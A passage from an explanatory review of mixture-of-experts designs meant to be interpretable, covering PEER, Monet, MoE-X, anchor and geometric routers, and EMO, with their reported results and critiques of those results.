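To find the best two experts, the router takes the two best rows and the two best columns, and computes only the four sums where they cross. The best two experts must be among these four. Any expert outside the best two rows scores lower than the two experts in those rows of the same column, and the same reasoning applies to columns. To select 16 experts from the full grid, the router compares the query halves with 1,024 keys and computes 256 sums, instead of comparing the query with 262,144 keys.

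The shortcut limits which combinations of scores the router can produce. For any two rows and two columns, the scores on one diagonal have the same sum as the scores on the other (9 + 5 = 8 + 6 in the table). If the experts in two opposite corners both get high scores, at least one of the other two must also get a high score.

*Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) used product keys to make models more efficient. Its design, PEER, has about a million experts of one neuron each, arranged in a 1,024 × 1,024 grid. For each token, eight separate queries select 16 experts each, so the layer uses up to 128 neurons. PEER replaced the feed-forward block in only one middle layer of each test model. With the same training compute, the best PEER model had a perplexity of 16.5 on web text, compared with 17.1 for a model with 128 full-size experts in that layer and 18.3 for a dense model. The router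 used nearly all the experts, though unevenly. The paper did not study what the experts respond to.

### Building 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

Product keys reduce the work of selecting experts but not the memory needed to store them. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, calculate that a million PEER experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with 2,048 dimensions. Their design, Monet, is meant to be interpretable and has 262,144 experts in every layer. To save memory, it arranges the experts in a grid and builds each one from two shared parts. In one version, all experts in a row share their first weight matrix, and all experts in a column share their second. In the other, each expert gets half of its neurons from its row and half from its column. The 1.4-billion-parameter model stores about 34 million expert weights per layer, whereas separate experts of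 the same size would need 17 billion.

The number of experts is therefore somewhat misleading. Each expert in Monet has 16 neurons, but a layer has only 8,192 different neurons, each shared by 512 experts. Monet also reuses its routing choices for four consecutive layers, so a numbered expert is a set of four networks, one per layer.

Park and colleagues show the tokens with the highest routing scores for selected experts. One expert responds to the names of U.S. states, including the abbreviation "Va." and fragments such as "owa". Another responds to "Maxwell" and "Einstein" in texts on physics. Two experts respond to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues take this as evidence that experts respond to concepts rather than particular words.

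Some of their labels fit less well. Seven of the ten top examples for the "Bay Areas" expert are the word "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority", so it may respond to regional agencies or place names more generally. The "chemical compounds" expert responds to "SO2" but also to products named "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which suggests that it responds to letters followed by numbers. Park and colleagues also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts but did not score the descriptions, whereas Herbst and colleagues did score descriptions of ordinary experts.

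### Removing a subject or a programming language

Park and colleagues' main evidence comes from deleting experts. They sorted the questions in MMLU into 14 domains and assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other. About a third of the experts met this condition. Deleting one domain's experts lowered accuracy in that domain by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, with an average of 2.7. Accuracy in the other domains rarely fell by more than two points.

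The pattern is selective, but the model answered only about 35% of MMLU questions correctly to begin with, compared with 25% for guessing. The domains also vary in size. In engineering, the drop of 4.1 points amounts to six of 145 questions.

Deletion was less selective in the models that Park and colleagues compared with Monet, but they did not treat all the models alike. None of OLMoE's experts met the condition for a domain expert, so Park and colleagues deleted the most active expert for each domain, even though it might be just as active in other domains. In a dense model, they removed an average of 6% of neurons per domain, compared with 2.2% of experts in Monet.

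The results for programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts worked. Deleting the experts for a language lowered this share as follows:

| Experts deleted | Share of all experts | Change in that language | Average change in five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | −30.6 points | −1.1 |
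| PHP | 3.4% | −26.6 points | −1.1 |
| Java | 5.2% | −20.4 points | −1.8 |
| Lua | 3.1% | −15.7 points | −0.6 |
| C++ | 4.1% | −15.2 points | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | −9.1 points | −1.4 |

Deleting the JavaScript experts lowered the Python score by only 0.2 points, even though there were three times as many of them as Python experts, so the number of deleted experts can't explain the damage from deleting the Python experts. Without its Python experts, the model completed one Python function with a shell script and another with C-style code, so it seems to have lost the form of the language. Programming languages differ in vocabulary and syntax, which makes them easier to separate than biology and medicine.

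In another test, Park and colleagues deleted the 4.1% of experts whose routing scores correlated most with toxic text. The probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic fell from 93% to 77%, with no change in average benchmark performance.

Monet performs slightly worse than dense models of similar total size that Park and colleagues trained on the same 100 billion tokens. At 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters, Monet's better version scored 0.6 to 1.0 points lower on average across eight benchmarks, and 0.7 to 1.7 points lower when the prompt included five worked examples. Monet also doesn't save computation as mixture-of-experts models usually do. It runs all the parts for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, because this is faster in practice than gathering a different combination for each token. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needs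 about 8% more computation than the comparable dense model.

### Wide layers with few active neurons

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) use only eight experts per layer and make the activity inside each expert sparser. They reason that a layer is easier to read if it has many neurons, so that features don't have to share them, and if few neurons are active at once, so that features rarely interfere. A mixture-of-experts layer already partly meets these conditions, because it is equivalent to one very wide layer in which the neurons of unselected experts are zero.

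Their design, MoE-X, makes two changes. The experts use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. This reduced the average number of active neurons in a chess model from 4,091 to 166. The router also looks for experts that will have few active neurons on the current token. Counting them would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number from summary statistics of each expert's weights:

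$$\text{active neurons} \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of neurons in the expert, $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The estimate treats the weights as random draws from a normal distribution. For example, if the mean input is one standard deviation below zero, about 16% of the neurons should be active.

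Yang and colleagues tested readability on chess because the relevant concepts are known in advance. They trained small models to predict moves in games written as text, then checked how well neurons matched properties of the board. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for each property, averaged over properties. Reconstruction measures how well one can recover the board from the neurons. All the models had the same number of active parameters.

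| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| PEER | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Monet, shared matrices | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Monet, split neurons | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary experts, 2 of 8 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| MoE-X, 2 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

PEER and Monet, which have by far the most experts, scored below the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is product keys, which prevent the router from scoring experts independently. Their explanation is consistent with the restriction on opposite corners of the grid, but they did not test it by giving the same small experts an ordinary router.

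ReLU accounts for most of the difference between MoE-X and ordinary experts. ReLU alone raised the reconstruction score from 0.73 to 0.83, and the new router added only 0.01. In the dense model, however, ReLU slightly lowered both scores.

The experts' advantage over the dense model may come largely from width. The models with eight experts had 16,384 neurons available per layer, while the dense model had 4,096. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the result makes it hard to attribute the advantage to the experts themselves.

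Yang and colleagues also trained models on ordinary language, with up to 555 million active parameters, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 1,000 random neurons. Labels for the smaller MoE-X model predicted the neurons' activity about as well as labels for the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 predicted theirs. Labels for the larger MoE-X model did better, but that comparison favors MoE-X because the autoencoder was trained on the small version of GPT-2. Heap and colleagues found that labels can also score well on networks with random weights. MoE-X performed close to models with ordinary experts. At the larger size, its perplexity on web text was 14.8, against 15.4 for the model with ordinary experts.

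### Routers with readable directions

Other designs are meant to make the router's choices readable. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) gives each expert a learned vector called an anchor. The router selects the experts whose anchors are closest in direction to the hidden state, so one can explain a choice by looking at which tokens lie near the chosen expert's anchor.

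An ordinary linear router offers much the same information. Its score for an expert is

$$w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos(w_i, h)$$

and the length of $h$ is the same for every expert. If all the rows $w_i$ had equal lengths, the linear router would select exactly the same experts as a router that used those rows as anchors. One can therefore read its rows as directions too.

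Ternovtsii and Bilak trained matching models with and without anchors, each with 256 experts per layer and 295 million parameters. They had three language models rate the coherence of each expert's most characteristic tokens from 1 to 10. Anchors raised the average rating by only 0.12 to 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant. The language models classified 44–54% of the experts as syntactic and 18–37% as semantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training procedure determines specialization, while anchors make it easier to inspect.

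A router's choice of expert can be easy to trace but hard to understand. In one example sentence, the router sent "film" mainly to an expert whose top tokens include "film" and "movie". But it sent "1995" mainly to one whose top tokens include "Tri", "cost" and "red", and "reviews" mainly to one whose top tokens include a hyphen, "und" and a percent sign.

### Experts with a single neuron

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) combines a similar router with single-neuron experts. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts each, or 8,192 experts in total. The router compares each token with every expert in the layer, so it doesn't need product keys.

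They describe these experts as "monosemantic by construction", because each reads one direction in the hidden state and writes one direction back. But this is also true of every neuron in a simple dense block, and such neurons are often polysemantic. When they projected each expert's output direction onto the vocabulary and read the top ten words, they found that 65% of experts were moderately polysemantic. About 15% had a single clear theme, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after", 8% seemed to turn one concept into another, and 12% handled very common tokens and tokenizer artifacts. They did not compare these results with a dense model, so it is unclear whether 15% is high.

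Their best-known example is the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". They report that 86% of the experts differ between the two uses. The model they tested selects four experts three times in succession within a layer. An overlap of 14% means that the two uses shared one of four experts in each of the first two rounds and two of four in the third. This is a much larger change than Olson and colleagues found in standard models, but it comes from one pair of phrases, and they did not compare two phrases about rivers.

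Ternovtsii and Bilak also tested whether the themes predict what experts do. Shifting the router toward an expert for time words roughly quadrupled the probability of those words in the median case across 44 prompts. Blocking one expert for time words lowered their probability by 34%, and blocking one for places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers or connecting words had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert is rarely among the few that run. Shifting the router toward an expert also worked in a model with a linear router, so the effect doesn't depend on the geometric design.

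### Does small size help, and does it scale?

These designs give only mixed evidence that small experts are more readable. Monet's deletion tests suggest that dividing a model into very small experts can isolate a programming language, but in the chess test its neurons were less readable than those of a dense model. In a more direct comparison, Ternovtsii and Bilak doubled the number of experts in their anchor models from 128 to 256, keeping the experts' size and the number used per token the same. The coherence of the experts' top tokens was practically unchanged (0.362 and 0.363 on a measure of similarity between tokens). Each model was trained only once, and the comparison did not test smaller experts.

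Experts that are readable individually could still be hard to read in combination. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 status report on a project that builds on PEER and Monet, gives an example: one expert alone might mean "dog", another alone "cat", and the two together "bird", so labels for the individual experts would miss the third meaning. The project allows up to 12 active experts per layer, so many combinations are possible. It reports groups of experts for code, biomedical text and academic citations, but has not yet shown that individual experts are monosemantic. The experiments used fewer than a billion parameters, and its author wants to see results with at least 8 billion before trusting that the approach will scale.

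The largest Monet model has 4.1 billion parameters, and the other models with readable neurons or anchors are much smaller. The large released models discussed earlier have at most 512 experts per layer, and their developers did not design them to be readable. It is therefore unknown whether experts in the designs meant to be readable would stay that way in a large model trained on trillions of tokens, or whether the small loss in performance would grow.

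A less ambitious design makes groups of experts readable instead of individual ones, and it has reached a larger scale. *EMO* describes a released model with 14 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that uses 8 of 128 experts per token. During training, the router averages its probabilities over a document, picks a pool of experts from the result and restricts every token in the document to that pool. The pool size varies at random so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes. Similar documents come to use similar pools without being labeled by subject. Load balancing covers many documents at once so that it doesn't conflict with restricting each document to a pool.

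Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's accuracy on MMLU by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for a standard model with the same architecture and training data. With 12.5% of the experts, EMO lost about three points and the standard model about 15. With all their experts, the two models performed similarly on MMLU, at 42.8% and 42.4%, though EMO did slightly worse on grade-school math, at 12.0% against 13.9%. A small group of experts can therefore be nearly sufficient for a subject in a model of this size, even if no single expert in the group has a clear meaning.
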